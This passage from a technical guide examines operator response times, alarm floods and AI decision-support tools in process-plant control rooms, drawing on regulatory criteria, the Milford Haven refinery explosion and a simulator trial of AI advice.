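If the invented vessel also has an AI tool that detects the stuck valve at minute 1, three minutes before the ordinary alarm, the formula gives 12 − 1 − 3 = 8 minutes. But the operator does not yet know whether the tool is right, and spends 4 minutes checking. This is verification time, the time an operator spends checking an AI output before acting on it. That leaves 4 minutes for the response, one minute less than the 5 available with the ordinary alarm alone.

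Of the ten crews above, two were too late with 5 minutes available. With 4 minutes, three would be too late and two more would finish just as the time ran out.

The general rule follows by subtracting one case from the other. With the ordinary alarm, the operator has the time to the limit, minus the time to the alarm, minus the time for the action to work. With the AI warning, the operator has the time to the limit, minus the time to the AI warning, minus the time for the action to work, minus the added verification time. The limit and the action appear in both and cancel out, which leaves:

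**minutes gained = lead of the AI warning over the alarm − verification time added**

An AI warning gives the operator more time only if the time gained by warning earlier exceeds the extra time spent verifying it. The table shows examples for the same vessel with different numbers.

| AI warning at minute | Lead over the alarm | Verification added | Time left to respond | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
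| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 minute lost |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 minutes gained |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 minutes lost |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 minutes gained |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 minute lost |

An early warning can help if the operator can check it in less time than it gains, such as half a minute for a warning that comes one minute early. Even a warning three minutes early can do harm if the operator takes longer than that to check it. A crew that is slow to respond may well be slow to check too, so using the average checking time would hide the cases that matter most. In slow processes, warnings can come much earlier. If an AI tool detects a drifting temperature 40 minutes before the alarm, spending ten minutes checking is worthwhile, although the operator was probably less short of time anyway.

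Only the time that the AI warning adds to the operator's existing work counts, and designers can reduce it. In the task analysis, the operator spent 2.5 minutes checking the sensor and diagnosing the fault. If the 4 minutes spent on the AI warning go into checking those same readings, the operator doesn't have to check them again, and the added time falls to 1.5 minutes. The warning then gains the operator 1.5 minutes. If the 4 minutes go into reading the tool's explanation of itself, the operator still has to diagnose the fault. The tool should therefore show the second pressure sensor, the two flows and the valve position next to its message. ONR asks for something similar when it says that a transparent system lets people verify its output independently.

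The lost minute in the first example is also partly avoidable. The ordinary alarm still sounds at minute 4, when the operator has been checking for three minutes. An operator who stops checking then and responds to the alarm has the usual 5 minutes. The operator loses the minute only by finishing the check, which is tempting when so little of it is left. In its procedure, a company can require operators to stop checking the AI and follow the alarm response when the ordinary alarm sounds. This works only if no AI filter has held the alarm back.

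The formula leaves out some effects that could give operators more or less time. A correct diagnosis may speed up the later steps, and simulator trials can measure whether it does. A false warning takes time to verify and has no benefit. If the tool is wrong nine times out of ten, operators will either spend much of the shift checking its warnings or stop checking them, and a calculation for a single event doesn't account for either outcome.

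### How much time is enough to rely on a person

Five minutes was enough for most of the invented crews, but it would fall far short of the criteria regulators and industry bodies use when a company wants to count the operator's response as protection against a major accident.

ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that needs protection in less than about 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when the operator receives an indication that a safety system needs to act, and they cover noticing, diagnosing and planning. The safety case may count on operator action only after that period, and if analysis shows that operators need longer to get ready, the longer time applies. Western European nuclear regulators also use 30 minutes but start counting at the event that sets off the fault, which gives the operator a little less time. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests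 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant.

For process plants, Akintoye and Harrow use the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes that the industry guide EEMUA 191 gives for a safety alarm. They calculated the process safety time for three faults on their unit: high pressure in the column, low liquid level at the bottom of the column, and high temperature at a compressor. All three times were well below the minimum, so they concluded that alarms could not provide effective safety protection there. They still gave each alarm a priority for the operators.

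These figures are round numbers, and ONR acknowledges that it did not base its own on measurements of how long operators need. It based the principle on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. A fixed figure also protects against optimistic analysis, since a company that wants to avoid paying for an automatic system has an incentive to conclude that its operators are quick.

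However, 30 minutes can be far more than a simple task needs. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already controlling the load, has few possible faults to consider and can always make things safe by stopping. ONR accepts that plants with simpler systems than a power reactor may argue for less time. At existing nuclear plants, it will consider earlier operator action case by case if the company can show why automation is not reasonably practicable. The alarm must then be obvious and unambiguous, the action simple and in the written instructions, and the result visible to the operator. The company must also train operators regularly in making the decision and include a margin in the timings. ONR warns that time may not be the main influence on whether people succeed. An operator who has an hour can still fail if the display is badly designed.

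An operator may act before 30 minutes have passed. ONR wants operators to be able to start a safety system early, or to repair the response if it fails, but not to switch off a safety system that is working correctly and still needed. An operator in the gas plant with six minutes can therefore try to save production by fixing the pressure problem, and an AI tool may help with that, but the company can't assume that this will prevent the accident.

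The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects British chemical and offshore plants. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, alarm, operator and valve as one function, with requirements that depend on how much protection the company claims it provides. If the company claims that it cuts the risk by a factor of up to ten, the function needs stricter management than an ordinary alarm. If the company claims a larger reduction, the function counts as a safety instrumented system with a human part and must meet the demanding standard for such systems. An AI tool that supplies the warning would presumably become part of the function and have to meet the same standard.

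Even a factor of ten, which means that the whole function fails no more than once in ten demands, is hard to prove by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that operators alone are late less than one time in ten, a company would need 29 simulator runs with no late responses. Ten runs with no late responses would be compatible with a true late-response rate of about one in four. Few companies are likely to run one scenario 29 times, so the claim also has to rest on the task being simple and on data from similar tasks. Nixon and Johnson, two HSE inspectors, said in a 2026 presentation that companies vary in how they show that operators can detect, interpret and act on alarms under real conditions, and called this demonstration fundamental.

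Until someone shows that an AI forecast is as dependable as the alarm it replaces, a company should base the operator's available time on the alarm. Suppose the alarm leaves 20 minutes and the forecast leaves 35. Using the 35 minutes would seem to meet the criteria for moving the fault from the automatic category to the human one. But the safety case would then depend on the AI giving its warning every time, which conflicts with ONR's principle that a failure of such a tool should not directly threaten safety.

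### When the time is too short

Detecting the problem earlier is often the cheapest remedy. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* includes the principle that alarm levels should be set so that operators can complete their response before the situation escalates. Moving the pressure alarm in the invented example from minute 4 to minute 2 would give the operator 7 minutes instead of 5. But an alarm set closer to the normal pressure will also go off when nothing is wrong, and operators learn to discount it. A sensor on the outlet valve itself would give an earlier and more specific warning, but it would be another instrument to maintain. An AI warning could also give the operator more time, minus the time needed to verify it.

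The company can also remove steps. Showing both pressure readings on one screen might save the operator half a minute at almost no cost. NRC suggests dividing the work among more people, or storing equipment where the operator will need it. Some steps are needed, though. Dropping the check of the second sensor saves a minute but removes the operator's best chance of finding out that the first one is broken.

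A prepared response saves the most time. The operator follows a rule decided in advance, such as cutting the feed whenever both sensors show high and rising pressure, and works out the cause afterwards. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) includes writing a troubleshooting guide for the operator in its five steps for qualifying a human response as a layer of protection. A fixed rule suits cases where the same action is safe whatever the cause. If it leaves the operator nothing to decide, a machine could perhaps carry out the action instead.

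Automatic shutdown is the usual choice when the operator would have less than 20 or 30 minutes to respond. It works in seconds and does not depend on anyone's attention, but it sometimes shuts the plant down unnecessarily, and a shutdown can create hazards of its own. Process Improvement Institute argues that companies are too reluctant to rely on people, since instrumented systems also fail, and that a human response can prevent unnecessary shutdowns. This argument is fair when an operator has half an hour and good information, but weak when the operator has five minutes, which leaves no time to find out whether a shutdown is needed.

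Automation must also fit the time available. Guidance from the Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) requires that the combined response time of the sensor, logic and valve stay below the process safety time minus any delay in reaching the trip point. It uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service life, because valves and sensors get slower with age and a shutdown system that was fast enough when new may become too slow.

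Wider operating margins help both the operator and the automatic system. If the company runs the vessel at a lower pressure or builds a larger one, the vessel might not reach its limit until minute 20. With the alarm still at minute 4, the operator would have 13 minutes, and even the slowest of the ten crews would finish with time to spare. A larger vessel also doesn't need to be verified. But a lower pressure can reduce production every day, and a larger vessel is expensive once the plant is built, so this choice is easiest at the design stage.

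A company whose crews fail a timing test can also recalculate the time to the limit at no cost, using less cautious assumptions. NRC allows this if the original figure was a deliberate minimum and the company can explain how much more time there really is. The new figure deserves suspicion, because the caution may have made up for something the calculation left out, and a team whose crews have just failed the test is badly placed to judge that.

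A company cannot justify relying on an operator when its slow crews cannot finish in time, or when the fault that causes the hazard can also stop the warning, as at Buncefield. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists four criteria for a valid layer, which must be independent, specific, auditable and dependable. An operator whose alarm and AI tool both depend on the failed sensor is not an independent layer, however much time the formula gives.

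*CRIOP*, a Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), cites the airliner that lost its engines to a flock of birds and landed on the Hudson River. The pilots had long experience, an excellent cockpit and an aircraft designed to land on water, and they still took two minutes to decide what to do. Johnsen and colleagues regard that as an exceptional minimum for decisions under duress. A control room operator who has to check an AI message first should not have to decide that quickly.

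## Keeping alarms and messages within what an operator can handle

The timings for the invented gas plant assumed that the operator had only one alarm and noticed it within half a minute. A serious fault usually sets off more than one. When the outlet valve sticks, alarms sound for the vessel's pressure, low flow in the outlet pipe and low pressure at the compressor downstream. If the compressor then trips, every machine that depends on it may set off more alarms. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, cites a tanker where a partial loss of power set off 206 alarms in 115 seconds.

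Most control systems show alarms in a list with the newest at the top. If the list has room for 40 alarms and 20 arrive each minute, newer alarms push each one off the screen after two minutes. The first alarm, which is often the closest to the cause, disappears first. A horn also sounds until the operator acknowledges each alarm by pressing a button, which has no effect on the process. At first the operator reads each alarm before acknowledging it, but as alarms arrive faster, the operator presses the button to stop the noise and may acknowledge a whole page unread. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends measuring how long operators take to acknowledge alarms, because very short or very long times indicate that they are not using the system as intended.

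This condition is usually called an alarm flood. IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers, describes it as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It treats the flood as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

Alarm floods have become more likely as alarms have become easier to add. An alarm once needed its own wiring and a lamp on a panel, but in a modern control system an engineer can add one by changing a setting. Schliemann-Haug notes that this is easier than finding out whether the alarm is useful.

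### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, lightning struck near the Texaco and Gulf refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and upset the process. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Over the next few hours, liquid built up in a knock-out vessel, which removes liquid from gas, and several operators failed to recognise this. The vessel overfilled, and an explosion followed.

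According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, the operators received an alarm every two or three seconds for hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. The system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informational, so operators could not use the priorities to find the few that mattered. The damage cost about £48 million to repair.

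The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE also found that the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, that people had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and that the operators' screens gave no proper overview of the process. With only ten alarms on the list, the operators would have had more time to doubt the display that showed a shut valve as open, but the display would still have been wrong. An overview of what was flowing in and out could have given them a reason to doubt it.

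HSE recommended that companies make safety-critical alarms distinguishable from other alarms and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. The same applies to AI messages, because they too affect the plant only through the operator's actions.

### The limits and where they come from

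A survey for HSE in the 1990s found that operators received an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. The industry guide EEMUA 191, published in 1999, set much lower targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) lists the guide's ratings, including two labelled "possibly" that Reising and Montgomery's team added to fill gaps in the scale.

| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Rating |
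|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | Fewer than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
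| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive, and operators will very likely abandon the system |

The international standard IEC 62682 uses similar figures. Schliemann-Haug reproduces those from the 2014 edition, which rates about 144 alarms a day per operator console (one every ten minutes) as very likely acceptable and about 288 (two every ten minutes) as the most an operator can manage. No more than about 1 per cent of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms, measured over at least 30 days.

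Under the one per cent target, a plant could be in flood for about seven hours in thirty days and still comply, because thirty days contain 4,320 ten-minute periods and one per cent of those is about 43. Those seven hours could be the whole of a serious upset. The same table sets a maximum of ten alarms in any ten-minute period, which is the stricter target and the one that matters here.

Averages hide alarm floods even more. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the example of a week with an average of 138 alarms a day, or 966 in total, which is comfortably within the limit. If 600 of those alarms arrived in one hour, the operator would face 100 every ten minutes during that hour, but the daily average would still be 138. An inspector should therefore ask for the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes of each upset as well as the monthly average.

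According to Emerson, a supplier of control systems, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote the documents. They did not start from a measured human limit, and support for the upset limit came later. Reising and Montgomery describe an earlier study in which researchers analysed videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator and estimated that dealing with an alarm took 49 seconds on average. Other research suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80 per cent of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds, so an operator can handle roughly one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes.

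By that estimate, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven represented nearly four hours of work. The two operators had 22 minutes between them.

The estimate supports the limit as a rough ceiling, but only if most alarms need little work. In the hypothetical stuck valve example, the operator took four minutes from noticing the fault to acting on it. Two important alarms like that would take up eight minutes out of ten. A company whose critical alarms need substantial diagnosis should aim for well below ten alarms in ten minutes.

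The upset limit has been very hard to meet in real plants. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. About a third met the target for normal running, and another quarter were in the manageable range. But every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms. Two peaked at only 11 to 20, though the researchers could not tell whether those two had good alarm systems or had no major upset. At 24 consoles, the peak was more than 100.

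The data date from about 2001 to 2003, and alarm systems may have improved since. But the companies had supplied more data from their better consoles, so performance across the industry was probably worse than in the data. IEC revised its standard in 2022, and EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, is now in its fourth edition (2024), so a company should take its targets from those versions.

### Ordinary remedies first

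The easiest way to reduce the load is to remove alarms that need no action. Engineers and operators go through the list and ask what each alarm is for, what the operator should do about it, and whether there is enough time to do it. If they can't answer these questions, the signal should not be an alarm. For example, a message that a pump has started as commanded belongs in the event log. On a cruise ship in Schliemann-Haug's review, 42 per cent of the 370 alarms on a 40-hour voyage needed no intervention. The figure comes from only one ship, but it gives an idea of what checking an alarm list can find.

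The next step is to set priorities for the alarms that remain. IEC 62682 suggests making about 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. A high priority only helps the operator if few alarms have it. An engineer responsible for one pump will naturally consider its alarms important, so somebody has to compare alarms across the whole plant by how bad the consequence is and how soon the operator must act.

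Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers around the limit. A deadband, also called hysteresis, stops this by using one value to start the alarm and another to clear it. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to run chemical processes, gives the rule for a high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h*:

- the alarm starts when the reading reaches *L* or more;
- the alarm clears when the reading falls below *L* − *h*.

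With a limit of 50 bar and a deadband of 1 bar, a pressure wavering between 49.8 and 50.2 triggers one alarm instead of a new one every few seconds. A deadband that is too wide keeps the alarm on after the pressure has recovered. Engineers can also add a delay so that the alarm sounds only if the reading stays past the limit for some seconds, but this reduces the operator's time to respond by the same amount.

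If a faulty sensor keeps producing alarms, the operator can shelve them, which means temporarily moving them by hand to a separate list. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls shelving a last resort. Operators may forget a shelved alarm and go home without mentioning it, so the system should return the alarm after a set time and display the list of shelved alarms at shift handover.

Suppressing alarms by plant state is the most effective way to reduce alarm floods. The control system holds back alarms that are expected in the plant's present condition, a practice the Norwegian guidelines recommend. During an emergency shutdown, for example, pumps are supposed to stop and pressures are supposed to drop. Alarms for these events only make it harder to notice the one that matters, such as an alarm for a valve that has failed to close. With suppression, the valve alarm may be the only new one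 on the list.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate distinguishes suppression from filtering. A suppressed alarm disappears from the main display but remains available in more detailed ones, while a filtered alarm is not available to the operator at all. The Directorate does not recommend filtering. Suppliers often use "filter" for both, so a company buying an AI filter needs to find out whether it suppresses alarms or makes them unavailable. The Directorate also wants a selection of key alarms, including all the important safety alarms, to stay visible and usable during an overload.

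Suppression can go wrong if the system misjudges the plant's state. For example, if a rule hides a compressor's alarms when the compressor stops, a faulty signal showing that it has stopped will hide those alarms from the operator while it is still running. An engineer can at least read a fixed rule, find this weakness and require a second signal.

That is one reason to use the ordinary remedies before AI. Another is that a model trained on alarm records full of repeated and unnecessary alarms will learn patterns that a deadband would have removed. But the ordinary remedies are also limited, because somebody has to foresee each plant state and write a rule for it, and a major upset can put a plant into a state that nobody foresaw. Reising and Montgomery concluded that there was no single cure, and that meeting the upset limit would take more advanced methods, such as alarms that change with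 the plant's operating mode.

### What AI can do with a flood

In the invented gas plant, the stuck outlet valve might set off 24 alarms in three minutes. An AI tool could handle these alarms in several ways, and a commercial product may use more than one.

**Grouping by likely cause** puts related alarms under one heading. The software compares the times of past alarms to find which tend to follow others, and may also use a map of how the pipes and equipment connect. It then looks for a starting point that could explain the rest. In the gas plant, the low outlet flow alarm came first and the other alarms lie along the gas's route, so the operator sees "gas outlet blocked, 24 alarms" and can open the heading to read them all.

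The method fails when two faults happen close together. If a cooling pump stops a minute after the valve sticks, its alarm arrives during the flood and may end up under the wrong heading. The second fault is then harder to find than it would be in a plain list, even though the display looks tidier.

Grouping also needs data that resemble the alarm floods it will be used on. *LMT* (2026) describes a method for finding causes from the text of alarm records and applies it to a real production machine that handles and tests parts. The researchers had only 97 alarm events from one week because operators often stopped the machine at the first alarm and fixed the problem before restarting it. A refinery cannot usually stop at the first alarm, so its alarms pile up and overlap. Tracing causes successfully on such a machine would be encouraging, but it would not show that the method can do so when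 275 alarms arrive in 11 minutes.

**Matching a developing alarm flood to past ones** relies on a library of the plant's earlier floods, each stored with its alarms, their order and the cause that people eventually found. When a new flood begins, the software compares its first alarms with each entry. A simple measure of similarity divides the number of alarms the two floods share by the number of distinct alarms across both. If the new flood has 8 alarms so far and shares 7 with the 10 from an earlier stuck valve, the score is 7 ÷ 11, or 64 per cent. An earlier compressor trip with 9 alarms, 5 of them shared, scores 5 ÷ 12, or 42 per cent. The tool would show the stuck valve as the best match, along with what the operators did about it.

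Some past fault will always be the best match, even when the current fault is new. In this example, one of the eight alarms does not fit the earlier stuck valve. It might be noise, or it might be the only sign of a leak the plant has never had. In the 64 per cent score, it counts only as a small mismatch. The tool should therefore be able to report that nothing in the library is close enough, and it should show the operator which alarms do not fit the match, because those are the first to check.

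**Ranking** puts the most urgent alarms at the top, regardless of when they arrived. A model can rank alarms by combining estimates of how severe the consequence would be and how soon the process will reach its limit. It can also learn from which alarms operators acted on in the past, but if they have ignored an alarm 200 times because it was a nuisance, the model will learn to put it at the bottom even when the hazard is real. Ranking is still safer than suppression because a wrongly ranked alarm stays on the list, though not much safer if the list is 200 lines long.

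If the tool suppresses alarms, a mistake can hide the decisive one. The operator has no reason to look for it, because the screen looks the same as when all is well. (Software that fails silently creates the same problem.) So a learned model should not be able to hide key alarms, and a fixed rule outside the model should enforce this.

**Summarising in language** replaces the list with a few sentences. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that does this for the engineers who run large cloud computing services. A first stage removes alerts it classes as noise, but more than a dozen critical ones can remain. A language model then writes one summary that names the root cause, explains it, proposes a solution and lists up to five of the most relevant alerts. The designers chose a general model over a slower reasoning model because the engineers need the diagnosis in real time. Good results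 with cloud services would not carry over directly to a refinery, because cloud services have far more alerts to learn from than a refinery has upsets, and a wrong diagnosis of a cloud fault does not usually put anyone in danger.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) applies a language model to process plants. A new alarm triggers the model, which receives a summary of the plant's state and tests possible actions in a simulation before proposing one. During an alarm flood, the software shortens the summary by dropping material in a fixed order of priority. Calls to the model must be at least 15 minutes apart, and each test episode allows at most 12.

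Both limits are sensible engineering, but either could hinder an operator who has six minutes to act. If a company has given the decisive alarm too low a priority, the software may cut it from the summary, and the model will write a fluent account of the upset without it. If a second fault occurs five minutes after the first, its alarm would wait ten minutes for a new assessment. Until then, the operator might have only the old summary on the screen, which would no longer match the state of the plant. A summary should show the time of its data and the number of alarms that have arrived since.

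The process studies of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of how these tools perform in a real control room. *OperAItor* uses a benchmark process with 22 alarms, about a hundredth of the number at Milford Haven, and the work on large reasoning models also depends on a simulated plant. *LMT* and *AlertGuardian* deal with real systems, but not with process plants. Even at a refinery, a percentage cut in the number of alarms would not show that a tool helps operators, since it can reach 95 per cent by hiding alarms they needed. A buyer should ask how often operators missed the decisive alarm with the tool and without it, and how long they took to find the cause. Both figures should come from alarm floods that were not in the model's training data.

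### Displays that rearrange themselves

An adaptive display changes what it shows based on the state of the plant or the operator. In the gas plant, the tool would detect that the alarms come from one vessel and show the readings the operator needs to check the diagnosis, so the operator wouldn't have to search through other screens.

An adaptive display can also hinder operators. Experienced operators can reach for things without thinking because they know where everything is, and they lose that advantage if the display has just moved something. The greater danger is that the tool selects readings that fit its own diagnosis. If it diagnoses a stuck outlet valve, it brings up the outlet and replaces the screen that shows evidence of a different fault. An adaptive display could therefore take away a good overview in the middle of an upset, whereas the operators at Milford Haven lacked one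 because nobody had designed it.

A safer arrangement keeps the overview and the key alarms in fixed places and lets the AI rearrange only one screen. The AI should leave controls where they are, mark what it has changed, and let the operator restore the normal view with one press.

Some researchers also hope to adapt displays to the operator. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether behavioural data can predict if operators will respond correctly to alarms. Such predictions could be used to simplify the display when an operator is falling behind. But a wrong prediction would remove information from an operator who was coping well and using all of it.

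### A second stream of messages

All of these tools produce messages of their own, and operators have to read them. EEMUA 191 has a simple formula for the load, which Schliemann-Haug quotes:

**workload = rate of alarms × average time to deal with each one**

If an alarm arrives every minute and each takes 30 seconds to handle, alarms take up half of the operator's time. The same calculation applies to AI messages. In an upset with ten alarms in ten minutes, at 49 seconds each, alarms occupy the operator for 490 of the 600 seconds, or 82 per cent of the time. If an AI tool also sends six messages in those ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one, the messages add 180 seconds. The total is then 670 seconds, which is more time than the operator has, even if every message is correct.

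The tool saves time overall only if it removes more than 180 seconds of other work, so it must spare the operator at least four of the ten alarms. If it groups the alarms so that only five need separate attention, the total falls to 425 seconds. If it explains each alarm in a separate box next to the alarm list, it saves no time. A company should therefore count AI messages together with alarms when it compares its plant with the limits. A message that needs a timely response is an alarm, even if the supplier calls it an "insight" or a "notification".

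### When almost every warning is false

A tool that detects problems earlier than the ordinary alarm also adds warnings in quiet periods. Most of these warnings can be false even if the detector is accurate, because the events it looks for are rare.

A hypothetical detector checks the process once a minute and wrongly reports a problem in 1 per cent of its checks. In a 12-hour shift it makes 720 checks, so the operator gets about 7 false warnings. A real event happens once in 50 shifts, and the detector catches it 95 per cent of the time.

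| | 1 per cent false positives | 0.01 per cent false positives |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings per shift | 7.2 | 0.072 |
| False warnings in 50 shifts | 360 | 3.6 |
| Real warnings in 50 shifts | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of warnings that are real | About 1 in 380 | About 1 in 5 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the first detector as 99 per cent accurate on normal data, even though an operator would see about 380 warnings for each real one. If each check takes 4 minutes, as in the invented gas plant, false warnings take up almost half an hour of every shift. After a few weeks, reasonable operators stop checking because they have learned, correctly, that almost all warnings are false. The detector may still catch 95 per cent of real events, but operators will probably dismiss those warnings too.

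Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught every real event, the share of warnings that are real would rise only from 1 in 380 to 1 in 361. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise that share to about 1 in 5, with a false warning about every 14 shifts, so operators could reasonably check every warning.

The usual way to reduce false warnings is to raise the threshold, the score at which the detector gives a warning, but a higher threshold also misses more real events and catches others later. If detection fell from 95 to 60 per cent, about 1 warning in 7 would be real, rather than 1 in 380, but the tool would miss four events in ten. That may be acceptable if an ordinary alarm still covers the same hazard, but it would be a poor trade-off if the company had removed that alarm because it trusted the AI.

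Another way is to require two positive checks in a row, which adds a one-minute delay. If errors in successive minutes were independent, this would cut a 1 per cent error rate to 0.01 per cent. They seldom are, because a drifting sensor that causes a false positive at 10:15 will probably cause another at 10:16, so the company has to measure the improvement on its own plant.

The tool can also use two thresholds. A weak signal adds a mark to a trend display for the operator to check when there is time, and only a strong signal triggers a sound. This works for a temperature that drifts over hours, but not for a vessel that reaches its limit in six minutes.

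Finally, the company should set thresholds for the whole control room, not for each tool separately. Twenty detectors, each with an excellent false-warning rate of 0.01 per cent, together give about three false warnings every two shifts. Only the company can calculate this total, because each supplier can show only how its own product performs.

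## Deciding what the AI should recommend: evidence from simulator trials

When the outlet valve sticks at the invented gas plant, an AI tool could help the operator in several ways. It could highlight the rising pressure and leave the diagnosis and response to the operator. It could name a cause, such as a stuck outlet valve. It could rank possible actions, such as cutting the feed or shutting down the whole unit. Or it could give a single instruction, such as "set the feed valve to 40 per cent". The more the tool decides, the more work it saves when it is right, but the more harm a mistake can do. If it highlights the wrong reading, the operator may only need to glance at a second sensor, but a wrong valve setting can make the upset worse as soon as the operator enters it.

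The company also has to decide when the advice appears. If it always appears, the operator gets it early but has more messages to read during the busiest minutes. Advice given only on request doesn't interrupt the operator, but an operator who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask. The tool could also show advice only when the operator seems overloaded, if the software can recognise that.

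An EU-funded project, Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, tested one combination of these options with 92 people on a simulated chemical plant. Its tool automatically displayed the fault, the likely consequence, a few steps to take and an exact setting. The tool helped in two simple upsets and made no clear difference in a hard one. The trial compared the whole package with no AI advice, so it cannot show which part helped.

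### How the tool produced its advice

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes three AI methods. Two advised people during the trial, and the researchers tried the third only afterwards, on recorded data.

A dynamic influence diagram makes the diagnosis. It is a network that links the plant's readings to possible faults, available actions and the value of each outcome. The researchers built it from expert knowledge and the physical equations of the plant. From the current readings it calculates how probable each fault is, and then the expected utility of each action:

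**EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)**

In this formula, *a* is an action, *h* is a possible fault and *ε* stands for the readings. *P* is the probability of the fault given those readings, and *U* is a score for how good or bad the outcome would be. The tool adds the results for all possible faults and recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose the readings at the gas plant make a stuck valve 80 per cent likely and a broken sensor 20 per cent likely. Cutting the feed scores −10 in either case because of lost production. Carrying on scores 0 if the sensor is broken and −100 if the valve is stuck, so its expected score is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −80. The tool therefore recommends cutting the feed, and would do so whenever a stuck valve was more than 10 per cent likely. If the engineers had scored the accident at −1,000, the threshold would be 1 per cent. An operator who disagrees with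 the advice may therefore accept the diagnosis and disagree only with a score that the engineers chose years earlier.

The diagram is "dynamic" because it repeats the network for successive moments and links each copy to the next. This lets it project a limited number of steps ahead and show a developing fault before the ordinary alarm sounds.

Because the diagram sorts readings into ranges, it can recommend only a range of settings. A reinforcement-learning agent supplies the exact number. The researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of fault, with a reward that rises as the readings approach their setpoints:

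**reward = −Σ |reading − setpoint|**

Each agent has one neural network that proposes settings and two that estimate how much reward would follow. Training uses the lower of the two estimates because they tend to be too optimistic. When the diagram identifies a fault, the tool activates the agent for that fault. The operator sees the agent's proposed setting if it lies within the diagram's range, and otherwise sees only the range.

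This check guards against an agent that proposes an extreme setting, but it does little to guard against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagram supplies both the diagnosis and the range. If the diagram gave a stuck valve as the diagnosis when the real fault was a broken sensor, the tool would activate the wrong agent, and that agent's proposed setting could still fall within the range.

The third method, a hidden Markov model, includes the operator. It assumes that the operator and the plant together are always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, and it infers the current state from logs of readings, alarms, opened screens and manual control actions. This requires two sets of probabilities, one for moving from each state to the next and one for what the logs look like in each state. Abbas and colleagues propose using the model to choose between leaving the operator in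 manual control and asking for permission to automate the recovery, but nobody in the trial received this kind of help.

### The plant, the people and the upsets

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 different alarms. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff members, and their average age was 25. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that each person had one hour of training and then about an hour to work through three upsets:

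- **Pressure control fails on the methanol tank.** The participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. If the pressure drops too far, air enters the tank and can form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour.
- **The main nitrogen supply fails.** The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
- **Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section.** This sets off an alarm flood, and the manual control doesn't work either. The participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator should have fixed the fault.

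The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with different support.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | Paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | Paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the AI advice, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence about the tool. In group 4, a button blinked whenever the advice changed, and participants had to press it to accept the new advice.

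### Faster in simple upsets, with no clear gain in the flood

*Managing the unexpected* compares the groups using data from 87 of the 92 participants. The table shows how group 4, which had the AI, performed compared with group 3.

| Measure | Pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter | Shorter | Not measured |
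| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No clear difference | Better | No clear difference |
| Share of runs that failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

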